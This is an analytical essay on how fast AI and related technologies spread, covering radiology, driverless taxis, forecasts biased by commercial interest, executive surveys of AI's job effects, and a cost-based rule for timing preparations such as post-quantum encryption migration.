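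British data suggest that this is common. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* had replies from every radiology department in the country's public health service. Three-quarters of departments used AI, most often to interpret images, but those using it for this were about as likely to report a heavier workload as a lighter one.

| Task | Departments using AI for it | Users who report less work | Users who report more work |
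|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 15% |
| Taking images | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| Prioritising scans | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Staff scheduling | 13% | 15% | 25% |
| Referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 0% |

Some departments had only just installed their tools, and department heads gave their impressions instead of measuring hours. Still, the best results came from drafting reports, which few departments had tried. Report drafting may soon become more common, at least in the United States. Rad AI, which sells report-writing software, projects that it will handle more than 80 million American exams a year, or 20% of the market, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026).

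Cancer doctors report much larger savings. Before radiotherapy, someone has to outline the tumour and the surrounding organs on a scan. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 76% of the centres that use AI in planning this treatment say it reduces their workload. The savings are probably larger because drawing an outline by hand takes far longer than checking one, whereas checking that a scan is clear means reading the scan. The useful measure after a demonstration is therefore the time the old method took minus the time needed to check and correct the AI's work.

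### The rest of a radiologist's job

Reading scans is also only part of the work. Researchers who followed radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar tasks. If f is the share of time that a task takes and AI makes the task s times as fast, the time needed for the whole job becomes

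T = (1 − f) + f/s

If reading scans takes up 36% of a radiologist's work (f = 0.36), a tool that halves reading time cuts the whole job by 18%, so each radiologist can handle about 22% more patients. The number of complex scans in Britain has grown by 5.9% a year, and at that rate rising demand would absorb the gain in three and a half years. The gain would not cover the existing shortage either, because British hospitals have 32% fewer senior radiologists than they need, and each one would have to handle 47% more patients to make up the difference.

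The 36% figure doesn't apply to every radiologist. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many now work remotely and do little except read scans. About one in ten radiologists in Britain works mainly for companies that read scans remotely, and their number has more than doubled in five years. For someone who spends 90% of the day reading scans, halving the reading time raises output by 82%. If AI displaces radiologists, it will probably start with these jobs.

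### Who signs, who pays and how many scans

American rules keep a doctor involved even where software could work alone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an assistive tool if it performs as well as tools already on the market, but a tool that works without a doctor must also recognise and refuse images it cannot handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few tools to have met this standard. It is used only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it refers the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor.

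Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. They fear that one software fault could harm many patients at once, while a careless doctor harms fewer. IDx-DR's maker addressed this by promising to compensate clinics itself. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists would save their salaries but lose those payments. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, nevertheless thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

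Payment can also spread a tool that doesn't help. Starting in 2001, Medicare paid radiologists $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used an early kind of cancer-detection software. By 2010, radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but didn't find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

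Medicare is paying for AI again. For up to three years from October, hospitals can claim up to $137.53 when they use certain software to flag urgent CT scans, according to RT Medical. If use of that software jumps in 2027, the payment may be the reason, so the jump would be weak evidence that the software saves time or lives.

When a service gets cheaper or faster, people often want more of it. Economists call demand elastic when it responds strongly to such changes. After Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. In the United States, which made the same change in the early 2000s, imaging per insured patient rose 60% from 2000 to 2008, and according to Mousa no radiologists lost their jobs.

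Rising demand doesn't always protect jobs, though. The number of staff a hospital needs depends on how many scans it does and how long each one takes. With 60% more scans, it would still need 26% more staff after a 27% gain in productivity. If productivity had risen by 98% for every kind of scan, it would have needed 19% fewer.

### A trial that saved reading time

The strongest evidence that AI can take over much of radiologists' reading comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or one in which AI read first. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that with AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms. A 2026 follow-up found that 12% fewer cancers emerged between screenings with AI, according to Boles Blogs. Those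 cancers take time to appear, so the follow-up came three years after the first results.

The Swedish clinics saved work because they had a second reading to drop. American clinics normally use only one radiologist per mammogram, so even those that fully accept the Swedish result are right to expect the same software to save them less work. They could save more by letting it clear some women without a doctor, but their insurers and payment rules discourage that.

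In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had been wrong about the timing of his forecast but not its direction, and that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called the forecast "way early". He attributed the error to cheaper readings, which had led to more scans, and to having pictured the job from a former student who only read scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but does not know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

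### Driverless cars

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no driver. Five years later Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. During those years, leaders of some of the world's largest car and technology companies predicted that much larger services would arrive much earlier.

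| Date | Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | By late 2019 Waymo served only a small area near Phoenix |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began taxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car |
| August 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | Large numbers of driverless cars in ride services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless venture in 2022 |
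| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | They provided 0.27% of all American ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | A driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its Cruise service opened in 2022; GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar | Up to 20,000 cars from two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo gave just over half a million rides a week in November 2026 |
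| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

Most of these people were selling cars or raising money, so they had reason to sound confident. But several had also watched their own cars drive well on ordinary days, which are a poor test of driving. Simple aids such as automatic braking spread through new cars in the same period because the driver stayed responsible for everything the aids could not handle.

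Waymo has since compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). That distance is long enough for a reliable comparison of injuries, but barely long enough to compare deaths, which are much rarer.

The same article reports that several Waymo cars drove into a stretch of California freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but California barred its cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets.

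The crash record and the ban are consistent, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle an unusual situation badly. Every car runs the same software, so the next one may make the same mistake. Regulators therefore have reason to stop the whole fleet, which they would never do to human drivers after one person's error. Forecasts of how fast driverless cars will spread should allow for such interruptions even if the cars keep getting safer.

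### When "overestimated" becomes "late but correct"

The general prediction that companies would run driverless cars as a business came true several years late, and people in several American cities now take driverless taxis every day. Some of the more specific promises were wrong. Ford promised its own service, then closed the venture that was building it. Zimmer predicted that a majority of rides would be driverless, and the whole industry is still a long way from that.

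How late a forecast can be and still count as correct depends on the decision it was meant to inform. A medical student who avoided radiology because of Hinton's forecast would have finished training around 2022 and could have worked into the 2050s. If AI reads nearly all scans by 2035, that student may be glad of the warning. A hospital that cut its 2021 staffing because of the same forecast would have been short of radiologists for years, even if AI later succeeded, and that success would not make up for the shortage.

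A forecast is late but correct for a given decision if the event happens as described and relying on the original date was still worthwhile. For investors, a long wait is often enough to make the forecast wrong. If an investor requires a return of 10% a year and a payoff expected in five years arrives in fifteen, it is worth only 39% of what they counted on.

Hinton now expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end", but this forecast cannot be checked because it has no date. A checkable version would specify a year, a share of scans and whether a scan counts if a radiologist still signs the report.

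Missed dates can also lead people to expect too little. Waymo provided about 150,000 rides a week in autumn 2024 and now provides more than three times as many. If the American ride-hailing market has stayed about the same size, Waymo alone has around 0.9% of it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, started from the 0.27% share and assumed that it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 7.3% in 2027.

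Mayland's path implies about 1.1% for late 2026, close to Waymo's estimated share, and other companies add a little to that. Reaching the experts' figure would take roughly eightfold growth in a year, so the experts have probably repeated the error of 2016 on a smaller scale. But a city that ignores driverless cars because of the missed promises could be just as wrong. On Mayland's path, driverless cars would provide more than one ride in six by 2030, and a city may need most of the time until then to change its kerbs, traffic rules and emergency procedures.

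### Replacing a task or redesigning the system

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who are among the best-known writers on the economics of AI, made the same mistake. They argued in *Prediction Machines* that AI was making predictions cheap, and that this would quickly change how businesses worked. They begin their next book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), by admitting that they had expected adoption too soon. According to Digital Economy Dispatches' *The AI Illusion* (2023), they had considered the economics of the technology but not the systems in which people would use it.

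They now distinguish three levels of adoption. A point solution uses AI for one task and leaves everything else unchanged, as when a bank replaces its method of spotting fraudulent payments with a better one. An application solution is a new product built around AI, such as a customer service chatbot. A system solution redesigns the whole process, for example by reorganising a supply chain around what AI can predict. They argue that most adoption so far has been of point solutions, while the largest gains need system solutions. Factory owners had the same problem when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts.

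The distinction explains radiology fairly well. A detection tool that adds a warning to a scan is a point solution, and it leaves the radiologist's day much the same. The Swedish clinics redesigned the procedure slightly by using AI to decide how many people needed to read each mammogram, which reduced the reading workload by 44%. A hospital can benefit from AI without reorganizing completely, but it usually has to drop some existing work.

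The consultancy Gartner found in 2020 that 53% of companies' AI models went from pilot to regular use, and in 2022 that 54% did, according to Digital Economy Dispatches. Both figures predate ChatGPT. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) compares general chatbots with generative AI tools built for a particular business process. Half of organisations had piloted a general chatbot, and 40% had successfully put one into use. Only 20% had piloted a specialised tool, and 5% had put one into use.

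The last figure, 5%, is a share of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot, so it doesn't support the headlines claiming that 95% of AI pilots fail. Among organisations that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded with a specialised tool and four in five with a general chatbot. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would expect this difference, since a chatbot fits into a worker's existing day, while a specialised tool needs access to records and a change in procedure. Many of the specialised tools may also have been worse than the chatbots that staff already had. The sample was small, and the researchers relied on the organisations' own accounts of success.

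AI agents were at an earlier stage. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere, and another 39% were experimenting with them. No more than 10% reported expanding their use in any single business function. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate current use. But the reliability arithmetic affects agents more than chatbots, because a person reads each chatbot answer before using it, while an agent may take 50 further steps based on a mistake.

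Some organisations have moved much faster. According to Mousa, machines make 94% of the decisions about which posts to remove on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Meta owns both platforms. Unlike organisations that read scans, it controls the whole process, needs no licensed professional to approve each decision, and can restore a post it removed by mistake.

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* also objects to using radiologists as a guide to other work. The law stops customers from hiring anyone else to do a radiologist's job. A competitor that replaced radiologists with AI would still have to pay them, and patients would probably sue it. Few office workers have that much protection. A company doesn't need a medical licence to automate its invoices, and it can correct most errors by sending a new invoice. It may still have to connect old databases and persuade staff to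 change their routine, but it should plan for a much shorter delay than radiology's.

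## How commercial and professional interests bias estimates

Most of the executives who promised driverless cars too soon were selling cars or raising money. People can make such forecasts in good faith and still be biased, because their interests affect which evidence they look for. For example, a company that wants to know whether customers are leaving may study only those who stayed. Interests also affect how people define success, as when they count the enquiries that software handles instead of those it resolves. They can also discourage some people from reporting bad news, since a manager whose bonus depends on a project has reason to wait another quarter before calling it a failure.

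Honest forecasters make mistakes too, so it helps to check whether the errors run in the direction of the interest. If honest errors were equally likely to be too fast or too slow, five independent forecasts would all miss in the convenient direction only once in 32 times. But forecasts of one technology are rarely independent, and people with nothing to sell may make the same mistake. A better test compares people who answered the same question at about the same time:

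estimated bias = average error of interested forecasters − average error of disinterested forecasters

Forecasters with no stake in AI have mostly underestimated its capabilities, so a threatened company that did the same may just have made a common mistake. Having an interest in the outcome also doesn't make a forecast wrong. Radiologists had a professional interest in dismissing Hinton's forecast, and it turned out to be far too early.

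### Two companies that ChatGPT threatened

Chegg sells homework help to students by subscription. On its earnings call of 6 February 2023 (*CHGG Q4 2022 Earnings Call*), about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, an analyst asked whether the chatbot had affected new or returning subscribers. The chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, replied, "Nothing at all that is noticeable." Chegg had taken in $767 million in 2022, and its leaders forecast $745 million to $760 million for 2023, followed by a return to double-digit growth.

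Rosensweig's answer may well have been true at the time. First-quarter revenue came in slightly above the company's forecast, and Chegg later said the damage began in March. His reasons for expecting business to hold up were weaker. He pointed to strong renewals and fewer cancellations, but a free rival would probably affect students choosing a service for the first time before it affected existing subscribers. New accounts were also growing, but only five weeks of the year had passed.

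He also assumed that OpenAI could not afford to keep ChatGPT free and would instead sell access to companies such as Chegg, becoming their supplier rather than their competitor. OpenAI continued to offer a free version.

On 1 May, Chegg (2023) admitted that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers, but still expected to benefit from AI over time. It cited its own research, in which 85% of students preferred study support that involved human experts. That figure didn't show how many students would pay for experts when a chatbot was free, which is what Chegg needed to know. The company withdrew its forecast for the year, and its shares fell by more than 49% the next day, as Fortune (2023) reported. Other executives could see that reporting bad news might lower their own companies' share prices.

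Third-quarter revenue fell 42% to $78 million in 2025, according to Chegg (2025), and another 40% to $46.5 million in 2026. Rosensweig now said that AI had "hit our business hard", according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). The breakdown of revenue supports him, although AI can be a convenient excuse for a struggling company. Revenue from academic services halved in a year, while revenue from job training, which a chatbot replaces less easily, fell only 6%.

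Stack Overflow (2023), a site where programmers answer each other's questions, also reassured the public on 8 August 2023, after charts seemed to show its traffic down by 35% or 50%. It said the charts used outdated data and that traffic was only about 5% lower than in 2022. It predicted that AI tools would create "a surge of new problems to be solved" and bring more developers to the site. Gizmodo reported outside estimates of steeper falls, 13.9% month on month in March and 17.7% in April.

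Traffic was a flattering measure because it includes everyone who reads old answers. The number of new questions better shows whether programmers still need the site's help. The table uses counts from the site's public database, as reported by PPC Land (2026). The last column extends the average decline of about 8% a year between 2018 and 2022.

| Year | New questions | If the earlier decline had continued |
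|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | – |
| 2023 | 789,000 | 1,228,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 1,128,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 1,036,000 |

In July 2026 programmers posted 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing more questions, so AI did not cause all of it. But the 2025 figure is about a tenth of what the earlier trend would have produced.

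Stack Overflow's leaders were far more worried than the August statement suggested. In The Verge's *Stack Overflow users don't trust AI. They're using it anyway* (2025), chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar recalled ChatGPT's arrival as an "existential moment". He assigned about 40 people, a tenth of the company, to produce a response by summer 2023. His recollection may be self-serving, but Stack Overflow did announce new AI products that July, which supports his account. A company's staffing decisions can therefore reveal more about its expectations than its public statements do.

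Stack Overflow also argued in August 2023 that web traffic alone would not measure success. This argument suited the company, but it proved largely right for its owners. By 2025 advertising brought in only about 20% of revenue, less than the company earned from a private version for businesses and from licensing its archive to AI developers. Techzine notes that the owners reported revenue growth despite the fall in questions. The company could adapt to AI even though its forecast for the public site was badly wrong.

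It also misjudged what would hold AI back. In the 2023 statement it called trust in accuracy the "one core deterrent" to adoption, since only 42% of the programmers in its survey trusted AI tools to be accurate. By late 2025 only 29% trusted AI, according to Chandrasekar, yet more than 80% used it for coding or wanted to. PPC Land reports that 51% of professional developers used it daily. A company that sells answers checked by people has reason to believe that nobody will rely on unchecked ones. But programmers can test whether the code works, so they can use a tool without trusting it.

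### Google's caution in 2022

Google presented a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but had not released it as a general chatbot when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. One explanation is the innovator's dilemma, which the business scholar Clayton Christensen described in a 1997 book of that name. An established company invests in what its best customers want and what earns the most. A new kind of product is often worse at first and earns less, so neglecting it makes sense each year until it has improved enough to take over the market. Google earned most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on anything.

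Christensen recommended giving the new product to a separate team with its own incentives. Chandrasekar, his former student, followed that advice at Stack Overflow.

The other explanation is that Google was afraid of releasing a product that gave false answers, and it had good reason to be. In February 2023, an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, included an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

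Anthropic also held back a chatbot, though it had no search business to protect. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, its chief executive, said that just before ChatGPT's release, the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure about safety and did not want to start a race. His account is flattering to Anthropic, but if it is accurate, a company can hold back a chatbot even when it has no existing business to defend.

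Google announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. If unreliability had been its only concern, it would have waited until its chatbot made fewer mistakes. Competition evidently changed its decision before better technology did, as the innovator's dilemma would predict. The timing does not settle whether Google had held back for commercial reasons, however, because a cautious company might also accept a risk more readily once a rival has taken it.

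Google has since closed most of the gap with ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini chatbot grew from 650 million to 750 million monthly users in one quarter, compared with an estimated 810 million for ChatGPT in late 2025. Google may have delayed its release to protect search, but it was still able to compete once people had shown they would use an unreliable chatbot.

### Amodei's forecast about code

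Companies that sell AI benefit when customers expect to need it soon. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant, and he said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as "90% of all the code produced", the broadest reading.

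On that reading, the forecast failed. The window closed in September 2025, and about half of professional developers used AI daily that year. If AI wrote all of the daily users' code and none of anyone else's, each daily user would have had to produce nearly nine times as much code as each of the others for AI's share to reach 90%.

The forecast was more accurate for Anthropic itself. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), which draws on a securities filing. That was a year after the forecast's window closed, although Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most production code by October 2026, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself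 Yet...* (October 2026).

Even a 90% share can exaggerate how much work AI has taken over. According to the same filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. If output grows 45-fold, AI's share can reach 98% even when people write as much code by hand as before. A company can face legal penalties for false figures in a securities filing, so the numbers are probably accurate, but it has more freedom to choose which ones to emphasise.

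Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had "gone about as I expected", give or take a year or two. He was talking about capability. An error of a year is small in a forecast about the next decade, but it matters much more in a forecast for three to six months. A software firm that stopped hiring programmers in spring 2025 because of the headlines would have acted far too early.

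The error favored Anthropic's interests, but one forecast is not enough to show that those interests caused it. Amodei had better information than outsiders because he could see how quickly his own engineers were adopting AI, but they were adopting it unusually fast. Anyone in his position, even without shares in the company, might have assumed that other firms would soon follow.

### A replacement that Klarna partly reversed

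Companies that buy AI can also have an interest in overstating what it does. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company was planning to list on the stock market, and lower costs would appeal to investors.

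In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept its AI assistant.

The original measure made replacement look easier than it was. Suppose the simplest two-thirds of chats take an agent three minutes each and the rest take 15. An assistant that handles all the simple ones then saves only 29% of the agents' time. One month was also too short to tell whether customers would later be unhappy with the service. Klarna's reversal shows that the company overestimated how far it could do without people, but the assistant remained useful for routine questions.

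### What executives and employees expect

Public announcements attract the most confident companies, so a survey of ordinary firms is a useful check. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. Yotzov and colleagues had reported in an earlier abstract that over 80% of firms saw no impact on either, which is compatible with these figures because some firms saw an effect on only one of the two.

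The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. The researchers also asked about 3,000 employees, all of them American, about employment, and they expected AI to raise it at their firms by 0.5%. American executives expected a fall of 1.2%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points.

Executives know more about their firms' plans than outsiders do, and they had less reason to impress investors because they were sharing their expectations with central banks and university researchers. They may still want to believe that their spending on AI will pay off, and the debate over adoption surveys suggests that managers can also feel pressure to present AI as a sign of efficiency. The executives' report of almost no effect so far is more convincing than their forecast because it goes against their interest in seeing AI succeed.

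Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by pointing to the executives' record. Over about ten years, executives who expected faster growth in sales and employment usually got it. But when one executive forecast employment growth ten percentage points higher than another did, the actual difference averaged only about five. Those were also one-year forecasts of totals that firms record, but no firm has a record of how many people it would have employed without AI.

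The averages also depend on how the researchers converted answers into numbers. Executives chose from five categories, and the researchers counted any cut of more than 5% as 7.5%. The 8% of firms that expected such a large cut account for 0.6 points of the average, nearly as much as the whole net fall of 0.7%. If those firms meant cuts of 15%, and the few expecting large increases also meant 15%, the average expected fall would be roughly 1.2%. British executives' expectations also changed quickly. In early 2025 they expected a fall of 0.8%, and less than a year later they expected a fall of 1.4%.

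Employees have a reason to hope that AI will create jobs at their firm. But even without that hope, they could be too optimistic, because they may not notice their firm gradually shrinking if it leaves jobs unfilled and lays no one off. British executives who expected cuts thought that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

Both groups answered only for existing firms, so their employment forecasts leave out companies that AI might help create and jobs that might follow if AI made people richer. A labour ministry that wants to know which group is right should track hiring and departures at the same firms, and compare those where executives expected cuts with similar firms where they did not.

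## How to set preparedness and governance timelines when the speed is uncertain

A labour ministry cannot wait several years to learn whether executives or employees made the better forecast of AI's effect on jobs, because retraining programmes take years to set up. If its preparations need more time to take effect than any warning would give, the ministry has to choose a starting date while the speed of AI's spread is still uncertain. The right date depends as much on the harm from starting too late or too early as on the forecast.

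### A rule for when to be ready

Suppose a hospital wants to secure its networks before criminals can use AI to break into them. Each year of being late costs L, and each year of being early costs E. F(d) is the probability that criminals have the capability by date d. If the hospital postpones its readiness date by a year, it saves E if criminals do not have the capability yet and loses L if they do. The expected change in its costs is roughly

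L·F(d) − E·(1 − F(d))

Postponing pays as long as this is negative. F(d) rises over time, so the best date is when the expression reaches zero:

F(d) = E / (E + L)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock before knowing how many people will want one.

If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, the hospital should be ready by the date when the chance of arrival reaches 10%. If that date is 2028 and the lead time is three years, work had to start in 2025. If the two are equally bad, the hospital should aim for the median date. With a median of 2032, it can start in 2029. The table applies the rule to one invented forecast.

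| Cost of a late year compared with an early one | Be ready when the chance of arrival reaches | Date in this forecast | Start, with a three-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 75% | 2037 | 2034 |
| Equal | 50% | 2032 | 2029 |
| Three times | 25% | 2030 | 2027 |
| Nine times | 10% | 2028 | 2025 |

Two institutions can therefore accept the same forecast and sensibly start years apart. Starting too early can leave staff and equipment idle, and a government that does so can also lose public trust that it will need later. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, evidently because nobody had tested it adequately.

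An institution that follows the rule with a 10% threshold will still be late about one time in ten, even if its forecasts are well calibrated. AI capabilities have tended to arrive sooner than forecast, so it may be late more often. An expert panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and anyone who had planned to be ready by then would have been 13 months late.

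### When the simple rule needs changing

The formula assumes that costs build up evenly from year to year, but some harms happen all at once, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid. If being late causes the same one-time loss, K, however late the institution is, it should be ready when the chance of the event in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet, reaches E/K, where E is the yearly cost of being ready early. If K is 20 times E, the threshold is 5% a year.

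The formula also treats the lead time as known, but institutions often underestimate it. The EU's preparations for its high-risk AI rules are taking two-thirds longer than planned. With the same overrun, a project planned to take three years would take five, so one that must be finished by 2028 should have begun in 2023.

The assumption that matters most is that the institution picks a date once and never looks at the forecast again. In practice it can look every year, and would start at once if the event happened. It should then start when

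P(event within the lead time) ≥ E / (E + L)

Suppose L is the loss from each year that preparations are late, and E is the loss from each year they are early. Waiting another year to start adds L if the event comes before work started today would have finished, and saves E if it comes later. If the work takes three years and L is nine times E, a steady 3.5% chance of the event each year is enough to justify starting now. If the chance is lower, the institution can wait and check again next year, and it may never have to start.

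The prospect of better evidence can justify waiting a little beyond this threshold, but only if the evidence is likely to arrive soon and could show that the work is unnecessary. An institution has less reason to wait if it could stop the work halfway without losing much.

Splitting the work into stages often helps more than improving the forecast. Suppose the hospital spends the first two years of its three-year project listing its equipment, writing a plan and training staff, and buys the expensive replacements only in the third. Once it has finished the cheaper work, its lead time is one year, so it can wait until 2027 to decide whether to buy the replacements for 2028.

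### Mosca's inequality

Encryption is a good test of this reasoning because replacing it takes years, and a late change cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve but ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. Engineers are replacing it with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should also be hard for quantum computers. Adversaries can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once a large quantum computer exists (The Hacker News, 2026).

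The mathematician Michele Mosca summarised the timing problem in an inequality:

x + y > z

If data must stay secret for x years, moving to new encryption takes y years, and someone can break the old encryption z years from now, then x + y must not be larger than z. Otherwise, someone will be able to read some of the data while it is still sensitive.

If data must stay secret for ten years, the migration takes four years, and the threat arrives in twelve, messages sent in the first two years will no longer be sensitive by the time anyone can read them, but those sent in the last two years of the migration still will be. The new encryption therefore has to be ready x years (ten in this example) before the threat arrives. The table uses illustrative figures and counts from the end of 2026.

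| Data | Must stay secret | Time to migrate | Exposed if the threat arrives before the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login codes | 1 year | 1 year | 2028 |
| Card payments | 3 years | 2 years | 2031 |
| Business plans | 7 years | 3 years | 2036 |
| Patient records | 20 years | 5 years | 2051 |

Nobody knows z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break today's encryption, so Mosca's inequality needs the readiness rule as well. Even if a hospital sees only a one-in-five chance of such a computer before 2051, it should start moving its patient records to quantum-safe encryption now if being a year late costs more than four times as much as being a year early.

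On 22 June 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods. The deadline is the end of 2030 for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key, and the end of 2031 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The earlier target for the whole government was 2035. The new deadlines also affect government contractors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The extra year for signatures fits the inequality, because a recorded signature contains nothing to decrypt later, so x is close to zero.

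### What AI found, and how the agencies responded

In late 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in both the new encryption and the old. News coverage often conflated the two, but they have different consequences for planning.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers that an internal version of Claude wrote about lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind the leading post-quantum standards. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice used in two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice-based systems, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

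The attack is far from practical. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2 to the power 1,000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. It is slower than previously known attacks, which were already impractical. It matters because it means that scaling the standards up in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether improvements will ever threaten the standards.

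The cryptographers nevertheless advised organisations to continue migrating, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, also said it remained confident in its standards. It asked organisations to migrate faster and said cryptographers urgently needed to revisit their projections because AI's analytical tools were advancing so quickly.

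The weaknesses in encryption already in use are more urgent, but outsiders know much less about them. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies are bringing their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

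Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable for organisations to migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He said that some people had treated the deadlines as more optional than the agency intended (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

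| Who is migrating | Earlier date | Date in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, most important systems | 2035 | End of 2030 (keys) and 2031 (signatures) |
| UK organisations, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Unchanged |
| Google | – | 2029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027 |

The British and American responses differ less than they seem. The United States had only recently moved to roughly the date Britain already had, and the NSA was addressing systems whose secrets may have to be kept for decades. The NCSC was also advising ordinary organisations, many of which will get the new encryption through automatic updates. Whitehouse said the new encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

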